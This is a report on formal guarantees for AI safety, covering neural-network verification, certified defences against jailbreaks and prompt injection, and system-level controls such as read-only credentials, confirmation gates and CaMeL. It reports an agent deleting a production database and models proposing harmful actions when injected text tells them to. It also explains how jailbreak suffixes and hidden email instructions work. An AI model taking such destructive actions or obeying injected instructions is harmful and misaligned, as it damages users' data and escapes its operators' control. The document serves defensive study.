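In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider concludes that limits such as incomputability make complete control of a highly capable AI unattainable. She defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. But a guarantee doesn't require full predictability. A company can know that an agent's credentials can't open the production database without predicting how the agent will plan a migration.

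### The prompt that always exists

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Yotam Wolf and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, if a language model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt can bring it out, with a probability that rises with the prompt's length.

They treat the model as a mixture of two text generators, a badly behaved one with a small weight α and a well-behaved one with the rest. A prompt works like evidence about which of the two is producing the text. If each sentence typical of the bad one multiplies the odds in its favour by e^β, then after n sentences the odds are roughly

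α/(1 − α) × e^(βn)

If the bad generator starts with a weight α of one in a million and its odds double with each sentence, it becomes about as likely as the good one after 20 sentences and more than 99% likely after 27. Training that shrinks α without reducing it to zero makes the necessary prompt only a little longer, because the prompt's length grows with the logarithm of 1/α.

The result assumes that the bad generator stays distinguishable from the good one in every further sentence, whatever came before, so a non-zero probability of bad output is not enough. If a model's one-in-a-million chance of writing a delete command came from random words with no consistent pattern, β would be zero and a longer prompt need not raise the chance. The result also assumes that the attacker can choose the prompt and make it long enough. A length limit could exclude the prompts used in the proof, but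 it wouldn't show that shorter prompts are safe, because the theorem doesn't identify the shortest prompt that works.

For a model that meets the assumptions, the theorem establishes the capability claim, that some prompt makes the behaviour likely. It therefore rules out a guarantee over all possible prompts. It doesn't rule out a guarantee over a restricted set S, and it doesn't estimate how often users will write such a prompt. It also covers only the text the model produces. If the server refuses every delete command from the agent's account, nothing is deleted even when a prompt makes the model write one.

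### From the model to the world

Dickson's most general objection is that proofs apply to symbols and rules, while harm happens in the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to check part of the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could show that the design was free of certain errors for every legal input, but not that the rover would land, or even that a transistor wouldn't fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

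This objection is logically correct, and no improvement in theorem-proving will change that. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that it applies equally to every other way of making AI safe. A company that relies on tests assumes that its customers will resemble its testers, and a world model at least lets people examine such assumptions. Engineering guarantees have always been conditional. A bridge's load limit assumes that the steel is of the stated grade and that nobody has cut through a cable, and people still have good reason to rely on it. Dickson accepts that models of bridges yield useful figures but calls them estimates, not guarantees, so this part of the dispute is about what the word "guarantee" means.

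The more important question is how likely the assumptions are to hold. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, even a flawless proof supports only a 37% chance of safety. The true chance may be much higher, since many model errors do no harm. To support a 99% chance over the same 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing that with 95% confidence would take around 300,000 representative steps without a model error.

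So the statistical problem remains, but it now concerns the model's errors instead of the agent's failures. This can still be progress, because engineers can compare the model's prediction with what happened at every step, whereas deletions are too rare to learn much from. They can also reuse a well-tested model of a database server when they replace the agent. Past accuracy is much weaker evidence for a model of human behaviour, because people may react differently once AI systems are common.

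### ARIA's programme

The largest test of these ideas in this report is ARIA's Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. Its aim was to use advanced AI under mathematical guarantees in fields such as energy networks and clinical trials. The hope was to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's actions.

ARIA has since narrowed the plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why he had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. ARIA had set aside £18 million for that work, but general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the money into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann, who later succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international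 agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. ARIA also dropped its next call for projects in physical settings.

By December 2026, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the programme was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Under the call for proposals, teams work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify a component for six weeks, then an independent red team spends a week trying to break it. ARIA wants the attacks because a specification can be incomplete, a list of threats can omit a real one, and parts assumed to be correct in a proof can fail.

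The call excludes attacks that rely on deceiving people, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or physical leaks. It estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks. The PocketOS token, which had more authority than its owner intended, would probably count as a misconfiguration, so even a perfect proof of the provider's code might not have prevented the deletion.

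ARIA says it changed the plan because of the speed of AI progress, not the difficulty of modelling the world. Ammann still lists energy grids and medical devices among the later aims. But the programme ends in late 2027, and most of its new applied work is on software, where even the critics expected formal proof to be useful.

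## Proving properties of neural networks

A neural network is a program, but unlike ordinary software, in which people wrote every line for a reason, its behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proofs about a particular network, but they can take an enormous amount of work. A network small enough to check on paper shows where that work comes from.

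### A proof by hand

Many networks consist mainly of ReLUs (rectified linear units), which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Take a network with two of them. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ can be anything from 0 to 1, and

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose harm results if the output y is too low, so we want to know how low it can go. We can't find out by testing inputs one at a time, because there are infinitely many.

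Interval arithmetic gives a quick answer by tracking only the lowest and highest values of each quantity. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1.5. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. Within these ranges, y is lowest when h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, so y ≥ −1.

This bound is sound, meaning that no input violates it, but it is loose because y never gets close to −1. The unit h₂ reaches 1 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and h₁ is then 0.5. Interval arithmetic loses the information that both units depend on the same inputs.

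To find the exact minimum, we can consider separately whether each unit is active (passing on its number) or inactive (giving zero). Within each case y is a simple linear formula:

| h₁ | h₂ | Formula for y | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 2x₂ − 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Active | Inactive | x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 | 0 |
| Inactive | Active | x₂ − x₁ | −0.5 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |

The minimum is therefore −0.5. A safety requirement of y ≥ −0.75 would hold, but a verifier that used only interval arithmetic could only return "unknown".

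Two units give four cases, and n units give up to 2^n, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units. Many of these cases are impossible or irrelevant, but *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method therefore avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

Branch and bound is a compromise between the two methods. It computes a quick bound, and if that isn't tight enough to prove the property, it cuts the problem into parts and bounds each one. One cut at x₁ = 0.75 is enough to prove y ≥ −0.75. Below the cut, h₂ is at most 0.75 and h₁ is at least 0. Above it, h₂ is at most 1 and h₁ is at least 0.25, so y ≥ −0.75 in both parts.

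Better bounds need fewer cuts. We can bound each unit by a straight line instead of a single number, which keeps some of the connection between the units. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₂ is never above the line (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. And h₁ is never below α(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5), for any slope α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, subtracting one line from the other gives

y ≥ x₂ − 0.75 ≥ −0.75

with no cut at all. A slope of 0 or 1 would give only −1, so it pays to search for a good slope. One cut then gives the exact answer. If h₂ is inactive, y equals h₁ and can't be negative. If h₂ is active, it equals x₁ − x₂, and a slope of 1 gives y ≥ 2x₂ − 0.5 ≥ −0.5. This takes two cases instead of four, and in larger networks the saving can be enormous.

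### Collision avoidance

The early test case for these methods was ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft whether to hold its course or turn to avoid another aircraft. Its advice originally came from a 2 GB table, which engineers compressed into 45 neural networks totaling under 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and takes five inputs describing the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out faults in encounters that were not simulated.

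Before 2017, specialised tools could prove properties of networks with only about 10 to 20 hidden units. Reluplex, an algorithm by Katz and colleagues, allows a ReLU's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent during the search, then repairs them. It splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times. Often, only about a tenth of the units needed splitting.

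Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in two specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead. The harder of the two proofs took an average of about 11 minutes per network. Reluplex also proved a property about distant and much slower aircraft for 41 networks, taking an average of 2.7 hours on each, but it ran out of time on the other four.

Reluplex also refuted some properties. In one case it found an input for which a network's advice differed from the original table, and the engineers planned to correct this by retraining. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so the mistake was in the specification. None of the proofs shows that two aircraft will miss each other, because they cover only the advice and not the flight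 that follows. Katz and colleagues left the connection between advice and flight to later work.

### The annual competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers each year at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. In 2024, a team led by Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois won for the fourth year in a row, according to *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024). Its tool, α,β-CROWN, runs on graphics processors and uses the straight-line bounds and cuts described above. The α stands for the search for good slopes, and the β for a way of including each split when computing the bounds.

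The rules are meant to keep the comparison fair. In the 2025 round, participants had to choose their tools' settings before the organisers published the final test sets, and all tools ran on hardware of equal cost (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

α,β-CROWN came first again in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. These are some of its results:

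| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

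The ACAS Xu problems include all those on which Reluplex ran out of time, and α,β-CROWN settled most of them in under three seconds. Two other tools also solved the whole set. Faster hardware explains some of the improvement, but better bounds matter too, since listing every case on a processor a thousand times as fast would handle only about ten more units.

For the three sets of image networks, the property is robustness, which means that the label stays the same if each colour value in a picture changes by no more than a small amount. α,β-CROWN solved every problem on VGG16, a network with 138 million parameters, but left many unsolved on transformers with under 80,000. Difficulty depends on the set of allowed inputs as well as the size of the network. Some of the VGG16 problems allow changes to only a single pixel, so the values of most of the network's units can vary only a little. The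 transformer problems allow every colour value to change by one step out of 255, and their designers had removed the easy ones. Transformers also multiply their internal values together, which is harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU is.

Researchers can train networks so that their robustness is easier to prove, but this makes the networks less accurate. One such network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, labelled 84% of the test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66% for changes of up to two steps. Another, trained to withstand changes of up to eight steps, labelled 57% correctly and was certifiably correct on 35%.

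A verifier can contain bugs. If a tool reports a counterexample, the organisers can check it by running the network on it. They can't directly check a report that a property holds, so some benchmarks contain hidden counterexamples or problems with known answers. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer and NeuralSAT gave 94.

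On the vision transformers, a tool named ACT claimed proofs for all 200 problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark's designers warn that the benchmark might not expose a faulty verifier, because they removed most of the pictures with known counterexamples. No tool found a counterexample, so a program that always answered "holds" would also have scored 200. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The organisers would eventually like every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

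Rounding can also keep a proof from holding in practice. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds at every step, so a result very close to the boundary may change from one machine to another.

Second place went to Vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers built in two months, mostly with the model Claude Opus 4.8. It settled 3,108 problems with no wrong answers. AI may therefore reduce the work of writing verifiers, although it can't remove the exponential worst case.

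Frontier language models are far beyond what these tools can verify. Leading developers no longer publish the sizes of their flagship models, but GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 1,300 times as many as VGG16 and more than two million times as many as the small vision transformers. A language model also runs once for every token it writes and feeds each token back into its input, so a proof about a whole answer would have to cover hundreds or thousands of runs.

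### Certifying by adding noise

Randomized smoothing avoids the problem of size by treating the network as a black box. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard result in 2019. To classify a picture, the method makes many copies, adds random noise to every colour value in each copy, and takes the network's most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ (sigma). If the most common answer has probability at least p_A, and p_A is above one half, no change to the picture shorter than

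R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

can alter the final answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a share p of a bell curve lies below. For p_A = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius R is about 1.16.

To see why, suppose the network classifies pictures on one side of a flat boundary as "cat" and those on the other as "dog". If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the cat side, the original picture must be 2.33 standard deviations of the noise from the boundary. Moving the picture by less than that leaves more than half of the copies on the cat side. Cohen and colleagues proved that a flat boundary is the worst case, so the radius holds for any network.

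p_A has to be estimated from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all give "cat", then by the rule of three, p_A is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, and the certified radius is 1.37. With 100,000 copies, all "cat", the radius rises only to about 2.0. The certificate covers every change within the radius, but there is up to a 5% chance that the sample gave a radius that is too large.

The guarantee applies to the voting procedure, not the network alone, so a company that certifies the vote but then runs the network only once per picture has no guarantee. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p_A, but it also hides more of the picture, so p_A tends to fall.

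A radius of 1.16 also covers only small changes to a picture. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the colour values, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. VGG16 takes pictures with 150,528 colour values, and a change of length 1.16 spread evenly across them alters each value by less than one step out of 255. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of length √3, or about 1.73, so the certificate doesn't cover it.

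### Small changes and meaning

A robustness certificate guarantees that nearby inputs get the same answer, but not that the answer is right. A network that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust, and a certificate for a mislabelled picture guarantees that nearby pictures get the same wrong label. The distance between two pictures' colour values also doesn't match how different they look to people. Shifting a photograph of a cat sideways by a few pixels can change nearly every value, though people can still easily recognise the cat.

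The mismatch is worse for text. "Delete the staging copy" and "Delete the production copy" differ by one word but may call for opposite actions, while "Wipe the live customer records" means much the same as the second instruction and shares almost no words with it. A database agent that treated all similarly worded instructions alike would be dangerous, and one that was robust only to small changes in wording could still obey a paraphrase of an instruction it should refuse. An owner and an intruder may also request the same deletion in identical words, so no distance between texts can show who has permission.

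The sentence classifiers at VNN-COMP are an attempt to verify properties that depend on meaning. One detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical queries. For each sentence, the designers generated misspellings and rewordings that kept the meaning, and a language model turned these into lists of 30 numbers. The verifier had to show that the classifier gave every point in the smallest box around those lists the same label. The verifier refuted 662 of the 1,080 properties. But a counterexample may be a point in the box that no real sentence produces, and a successful proof covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produced the numbers or the program that generated the rewordings.

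### Certificates for prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a model's safety training. Some jailbreaks add a string of apparently meaningless characters to a harmful request. In 2023, Aounon Kumar, Chirag Agarwal and colleagues proposed erase-and-check, a defence against added text. It relies on a filter that labels a prompt harmful or safe. To guard against up to d tokens added to the end of a prompt, the method runs the filter on the full prompt, then again with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to d. If the filter flags any version, the system rejects the prompt.

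The proof is that if an attacker added at most d tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the system rejects the prompt whenever the filter would flag the original.

This certificate doesn't depend on the size of the language model behind the filter, but it does depend on the filter's accuracy. If the filter recognises 90% of plain harmful requests, the guarantee covers only those 90%. Checking shortened versions of each prompt can also lead to more false alarms. With d = 20 and a filter that wrongly flags 1% of texts, up to 19% of harmless prompts would be flagged if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, but shortening a harmless prompt can make it look harmful, for example by turning "How do I kill a process that has frozen?" into "How do I kill".

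The number of versions the filter has to check depends on where the attacker may add text. For a 50-token prompt that includes up to five added tokens, it is six if the added tokens are at the end, 241 if they form one block anywhere, and about 2.4 million if they may be scattered. The certificate covers only added text, so it doesn't apply to a request that someone has reworded, translated or spread over several messages.

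SmoothLLM, also from 2023, is closer to randomized smoothing. It makes N copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and goes with the majority of the model's responses. Let a be the probability that one altered copy fails as a jailbreak. In the formal version in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the probability that the defence holds is

the sum, for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N, of C(N, t) × a^t × (1 − a)^(N − t)

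where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With 11 copies and a = 0.8, the defence holds 98.8% of the time.

The original certificate can overestimate a because it assumes that a jailbreak always fails once k or more of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested this on two known kinds of attack and found that their success rate falls gradually, not straight to zero. It therefore assumes only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes. Suppose that 80% of the copies have at least k changes and that ε is 0.2. In the worst case, a is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the defence works only 83% of the time. This figure is more realistic, but ε is estimated from attacks that researchers have already tried, so the guarantee may not apply to a new kind.

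*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that removes random parts of the prompt instead of changing characters. It leaves the fixed instructions intact and removes words only from the part an attacker could have written. Suppose that part has 100 words and each copy keeps 15 of them at random. If an attacker changes three words, about 39% of the copies contain at least one changed word and the other 61% are unchanged. So if the model refused 95% of the copies of the original request, it must still refuse at least 56% of them, which is a majority. With four changed words, the guaranteed share drops to 47%, which is less than a majority, so the certificate no longer holds.

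Cheng and colleagues also trained the model to handle the gaps. In their tests on Llama-3, the success rate of one family of attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless prompts. The 1.2% was measured on the attacks they ran. The certificate covers any attack that changes up to a limited number of words, but a paraphrase can easily exceed that limit.

Each of these certificates covers a single prompt. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) is an attempt to extend them to conversations, where a small chance of failure at each message can add up to a large chance overall.

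### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

The verifiers at VNN-COMP are given a network's structure and weights but no explanation of how it does its job. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examines whether such an explanation could make proofs shorter. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what procedure it has learned.

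Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers, each with about 8,000 parameters, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models all learned much the same procedure. A transformer uses attention to decide how much weight to give each item in its input, and these models gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller whole number. They then copied the number that got the most attention, which was nearly always the largest.

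There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. This gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. The researchers then wrote shorter proofs that relied on more and more of the explanation:

| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Try only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% |
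| Avoid trying every set of three numbers | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |

The middle proof works because attention blends the contributions of the numbers. A model that is right on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers, must therefore also be right on mixtures of them. This cuts the work by a factor of about four million and loses less than five percentage points. The shortest proof cuts the work by another factor of 16 but loses 25 points more, because it treats parts of the model separately and assumes the worst about each, even when the worst cases can't occur together.

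The same error arose in the two-unit network when interval arithmetic combined h₁ = 0 with h₂ = 1. Moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking the worst case of each partly corrects this error. Without this step, the shortest proof would have established an accuracy of only 34.9%.

The explanation also had to be accurate. Where a model's attention followed the simple rule more closely, proofs of the same length tended to give higher bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore uses compact proofs to grade explanations. A program computes a bound from the weights and the explanation, and a better explanation gives a tighter bound and a proof that takes less computation. The paper cites further work on the method from 2024 and 2025. Grading explanations may turn out to be the more practical use of compact proofs, since a vague or false explanation can sound convincing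 to people but will usually give a useless bound.

The result is limited as a safety guarantee because it covers only average accuracy when every input is equally likely. A proof of 95.3% accuracy allows errors on almost 800,000 inputs, and it doesn't identify them.

Scaling up is harder still, because every explanation leaves small parts of a network unexplained, and a proof has to assume that the resulting errors combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of several matrices separately, the errors were small, but the worst-case error for the product of the matrices was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound worthless. They suspect there is often no short reason why such errors cancel out in practice. One option they suggest is to replace worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens, as Wu and Hilton did for rare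 outputs.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a different method to GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. The method checks whether the predicted next token stays the same when the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model change slightly. With its bounds widened by a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the inputs for changes within a radius of 0.002, but random and targeted searches showed that some certificates were false. Widening the bounds by a factor of 2 instead removed all the known errors but reduced the share certified to 40%.

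The factor of two comes from these searches rather than a theorem, so the certificates are well-tested estimates, not proofs. The searches covered 150 different inputs to GPT-2 and a smaller model. Even if all of them had received certificates, the rule of three would still allow about 2% of certificates to be false. A search can also miss a counterexample.

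## Guaranteeing the system around the model

Frontier language models are too large for today's verifiers, but a company can still control what a model's outputs do. It can replace the claim "the model will never choose to delete the database" with "whatever the model outputs, the database will survive". The first claim limits P(B|c), the probability of the behaviour in each context, so it depends on everything that might influence the model's choice. The second contains no probability:

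for every output y that the model could produce, carrying out y does not cause B

Here y includes all the commands in a session. The claim covers outputs the model would almost never produce, so the company doesn't need to know how often the agent will meet a stray token, whether it recognises tests, or which model is running. For the same reason, the claim holds whatever prompt an attacker writes.

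### Read-only credentials

Suppose the company gives its agent a database account that can read records but not change them. The argument for safety is short. The server carries out a command only if the account that sent it has permission, and this account has no permission to change anything, so no command from the agent can delete a record. Written out in full, the argument uses seven assumptions:

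1. The server enforces its permissions in every case, with no bug that lets a reader write.
2. The account really is read-only. It inherits no wider rights from a group, and it can't call a stored procedure (a small program kept in the database) that changes records using its owner's rights.
3. The agent can't reach any other credential.
4. No other route to the data exists. For example, the agent can't erase the disk or delete the volume through the cloud provider.
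5. The agent can't give itself more rights or change the server's settings.
6. Nobody with more authority acts on the agent's output without checking it. A coding agent might write a clean-up script that an engineer later runs with full rights.
7. All of this stays true for as long as the agent runs.

At PocketOS, read-only database credentials would not have been enough, because assumptions 3 and 4 were false. The stray token gave access to the cloud provider's API, where the database's permissions didn't apply.

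Even if all seven assumptions hold, the agent could send every customer's record to a stranger, because the account is meant to read records. It also couldn't migrate the database or correct a phone number. The company could let the agent propose changes for an engineer to apply, but then safety would depend on how carefully the engineer checks them.

### A model that declines and a system that blocks

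Test results may not show whether a model declined a harmful action or the system blocked it. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) tested defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. One defence was an instruction telling the model to ignore such text. Another was a gate that allowed high-risk actions only if the platform had recorded the user's confirmation in a place neither the model nor the attacker could write to.

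Neither the gate nor the instruction let any attack succeed, even when the attacker rewrote 30 attacks over seven rounds. The model proposed the harmful action in 83% of cases with the gate in place, and the gate blocked it every time. With the instruction, the model proposed it in 37% of cases, and only the model's own behaviour kept those attacks from succeeding. The instruction also stopped the agent from completing any of 20 harmless tasks, while the gate allowed all 20.

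If 30 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three. There is no better limit for the instruction, but for the gate there is also an argument that covers untried attacks, provided that attackers can't forge the confirmations. Yin cites a similar gate that blocked every attack when its records were intact but let 8.8% through when 10% of the confirmations were forged. Yin is the preprint's only author and built both the defences and the main test, so the exact rates may not carry over to other agents, but the difference between the two defences doesn't depend on those rates.

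A more direct way to test a system is to assume that the model has already chosen badly. *Bounded Agents* (2026) does this by inserting the harmful command into the agent's session, so the result depends mainly on enforcement. Such tests still need a control run without the defence. One of the paper's attacks, which tried to remove a user, failed even with no defence, so its failure with a defence in place would not have shown that the defence worked.

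### Checking the answer instead of its author

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used one, a component called the kernel does the checking:

1. A person writes the statement to prove.
2. An AI model, or anyone else, supplies a proof.
3. The kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic.
4. The person accepts the statement only if every step passes.

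The AI's honesty and skill don't affect what an accepted proof establishes. A malicious model can waste computing time, but it can't get a false statement accepted as long as the kernel has no bugs and the proof adds no axioms. Ciliberto and colleagues compare this to checking the solution to a puzzle, which is easier than finding it. The organisers of VNN-COMP want checkable proofs from verifiers for the same reason.

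The same method works for software. Suppose an AI writes a program to migrate the database, with a proof that every old record will appear unchanged in the new one. The company can rely on the program without knowing anything about the model that wrote it. But it needs to make sure that it runs the version the kernel checked, and that the proven statement covers everything it needs. If the statement had required only that the new database contain no duplicate records, a program that produced an empty database would have passed.

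The verdict has to come from the fixed rules, not from another model's opinion. Yin first classed RARR, a method for checking whether sources support a text, as an objective check, but then moved it to the weakest class because a language model makes the judgement throughout. Such a check may be useful, but text that misleads one model could mislead another.

Nobody can check a forecast before the event, but a system can limit the harm from a wrong one. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for doing this. In one example, a skier can hire skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10, and has a prediction of how many days the skiing will last. One possible rule is to buy on day 5 if the prediction is 10 days or more, and otherwise on day 20.

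| Rule | Most the skier can pay, as a multiple of the lowest possible cost |
|---|---|
| Follow the rule, prediction right | 1.4 |
| Follow the rule, prediction wrong | 2.9 |
| Ignore the prediction and buy on day 10 | 1.9 |

The limit of 2.9 holds however bad the predictor is. A skier who trusted the prediction completely would pay the minimum when it was right, but could pay any multiple of the minimum when it was wrong. Zhao and colleagues warn that these guarantees don't automatically extend to free text from a language model. Someone first has to turn the text into a defined kind of prediction, decide what counts as an error, and prove a new result.

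### CaMeL: separating instructions from data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is a defence against prompt injection. A language model receives the user's instructions and the text it is working on as one stream, and nobody knows how to make it reliably follow only the user's instructions. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed using two models, one that plans and one that reads the text. CaMeL adds a way to track where each piece of data came from.

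Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who wants an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder:

1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which carries out the program line by line, fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
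3. The reading model, which has no tools, extracts the address. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a policy, such as "send only to known addresses". If the address is unknown, it can refuse or ask the user.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's whole inbox, the instruction can't add a forwarding step, because the planning model never reads the email. It might still cause the reading model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The 2023 design had no protection against this, and the labels and policies are meant to provide it.

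The guarantee is that untrusted text can't add a tool call to the plan, and that data from untrusted text can't reach a tool where a policy forbids it. It holds whatever wording an attacker uses, but it assumes that the interpreter, labels and policies are correct. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that it also assumes the user's request and the output of some tools are trustworthy. The planning model can also write a harmful plan without any attacker. No hostile text was involved at PocketOS, so the separation might not have helped, although a policy against deleting volumes could have.

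CaMeL stops attacks very well in tests, but its usefulness is disputed. The usual benchmark is AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in office work, Slack, banking and travel, and 35 attacker goals. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own defence. *AgentSys* (2026) tested CaMeL with the small model GPT-4o-mini and also found no successful attacks. In that test, CaMeL completed 30% of ordinary tasks, compared with 64% for an agent with no defence.

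These papers all promote rival defences and report tests of CaMeL in their own set-ups. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives an early completion rate of 67%, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a review, describes CaMeL's task performance as "comparable". Some of the gap in reported performance may come from different models and policies. A benchmark that counts every blocked action as a failure would also understate what CaMeL can do when a user is present to approve some of those actions.

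The policies seem to reduce task completion more than the separation does. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policies on. It completed about twice as many with them off, as did the paper's own system. This makes sense, because many real tasks require an agent to act on what it reads. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in an email, the account number has to come from the email.

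AgentDojo may also be too easy. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences on tasks meant to be more dynamic. Under attack, the undefended GPT-4o agent completed about half of the tasks, as it had on AgentDojo, but with any of the defences built on that model, the agent now completed far fewer.

CaMeL checks each call only when the agent reaches it, so it can't easily express a rule about a whole task, such as "close every ticket you open". The agent may also reach the last step of an unacceptable plan before CaMeL blocks it. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the plan before any tool runs. Their program turns the plan into a diagram of every order in which its steps could happen, and a standard verifier searches the diagram for a path that breaks a rule. For the database agent, a rule might be that no deletion happens until a backup has finished. If the verifier finds a violation, the program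 sends the path to the planning model, which tries to repair the plan. The check may reject safe plans because the diagram includes some paths that can't occur.

### Proof-Carrying Contracts

With CaMeL, somebody has to write policies in advance that allow useful actions and block harmful ones. *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, the October 2026 paper by Ciliberto and colleagues, leaves more of this work to the agent. People state what must stay true, and the agent has to prove that each action keeps it true:

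1. The parties write a contract with exact conditions, such as "spend at most 2,000 euros". They also supply a model of each tool that lists every state a call might lead to.
2. The agent proposes a call and supplies a proof.
3. A program called the Airlock works out what the proof has to establish. In every state that fits what the agent can see and complies with the contract, every possible effect of the call must also comply.
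4. Lean's kernel checks the proof. If it passes, the Airlock makes the call. If not, nothing runs, and the agent receives the reason and can try again.

Suppose a travel agent has committed 900 euros of a 2,000-euro budget. It can prove that a booking of at most 1,000 euros, including fees, is acceptable, because the total can't exceed 1,900 euros. If it could see only that earlier commitments were between 900 and 1,100 euros, the proof would have to cover the whole range. The Airlock would then reject the same booking, because the total could reach 2,100 euros. The proof also has to allow for changes in the world while the kernel is checking it.

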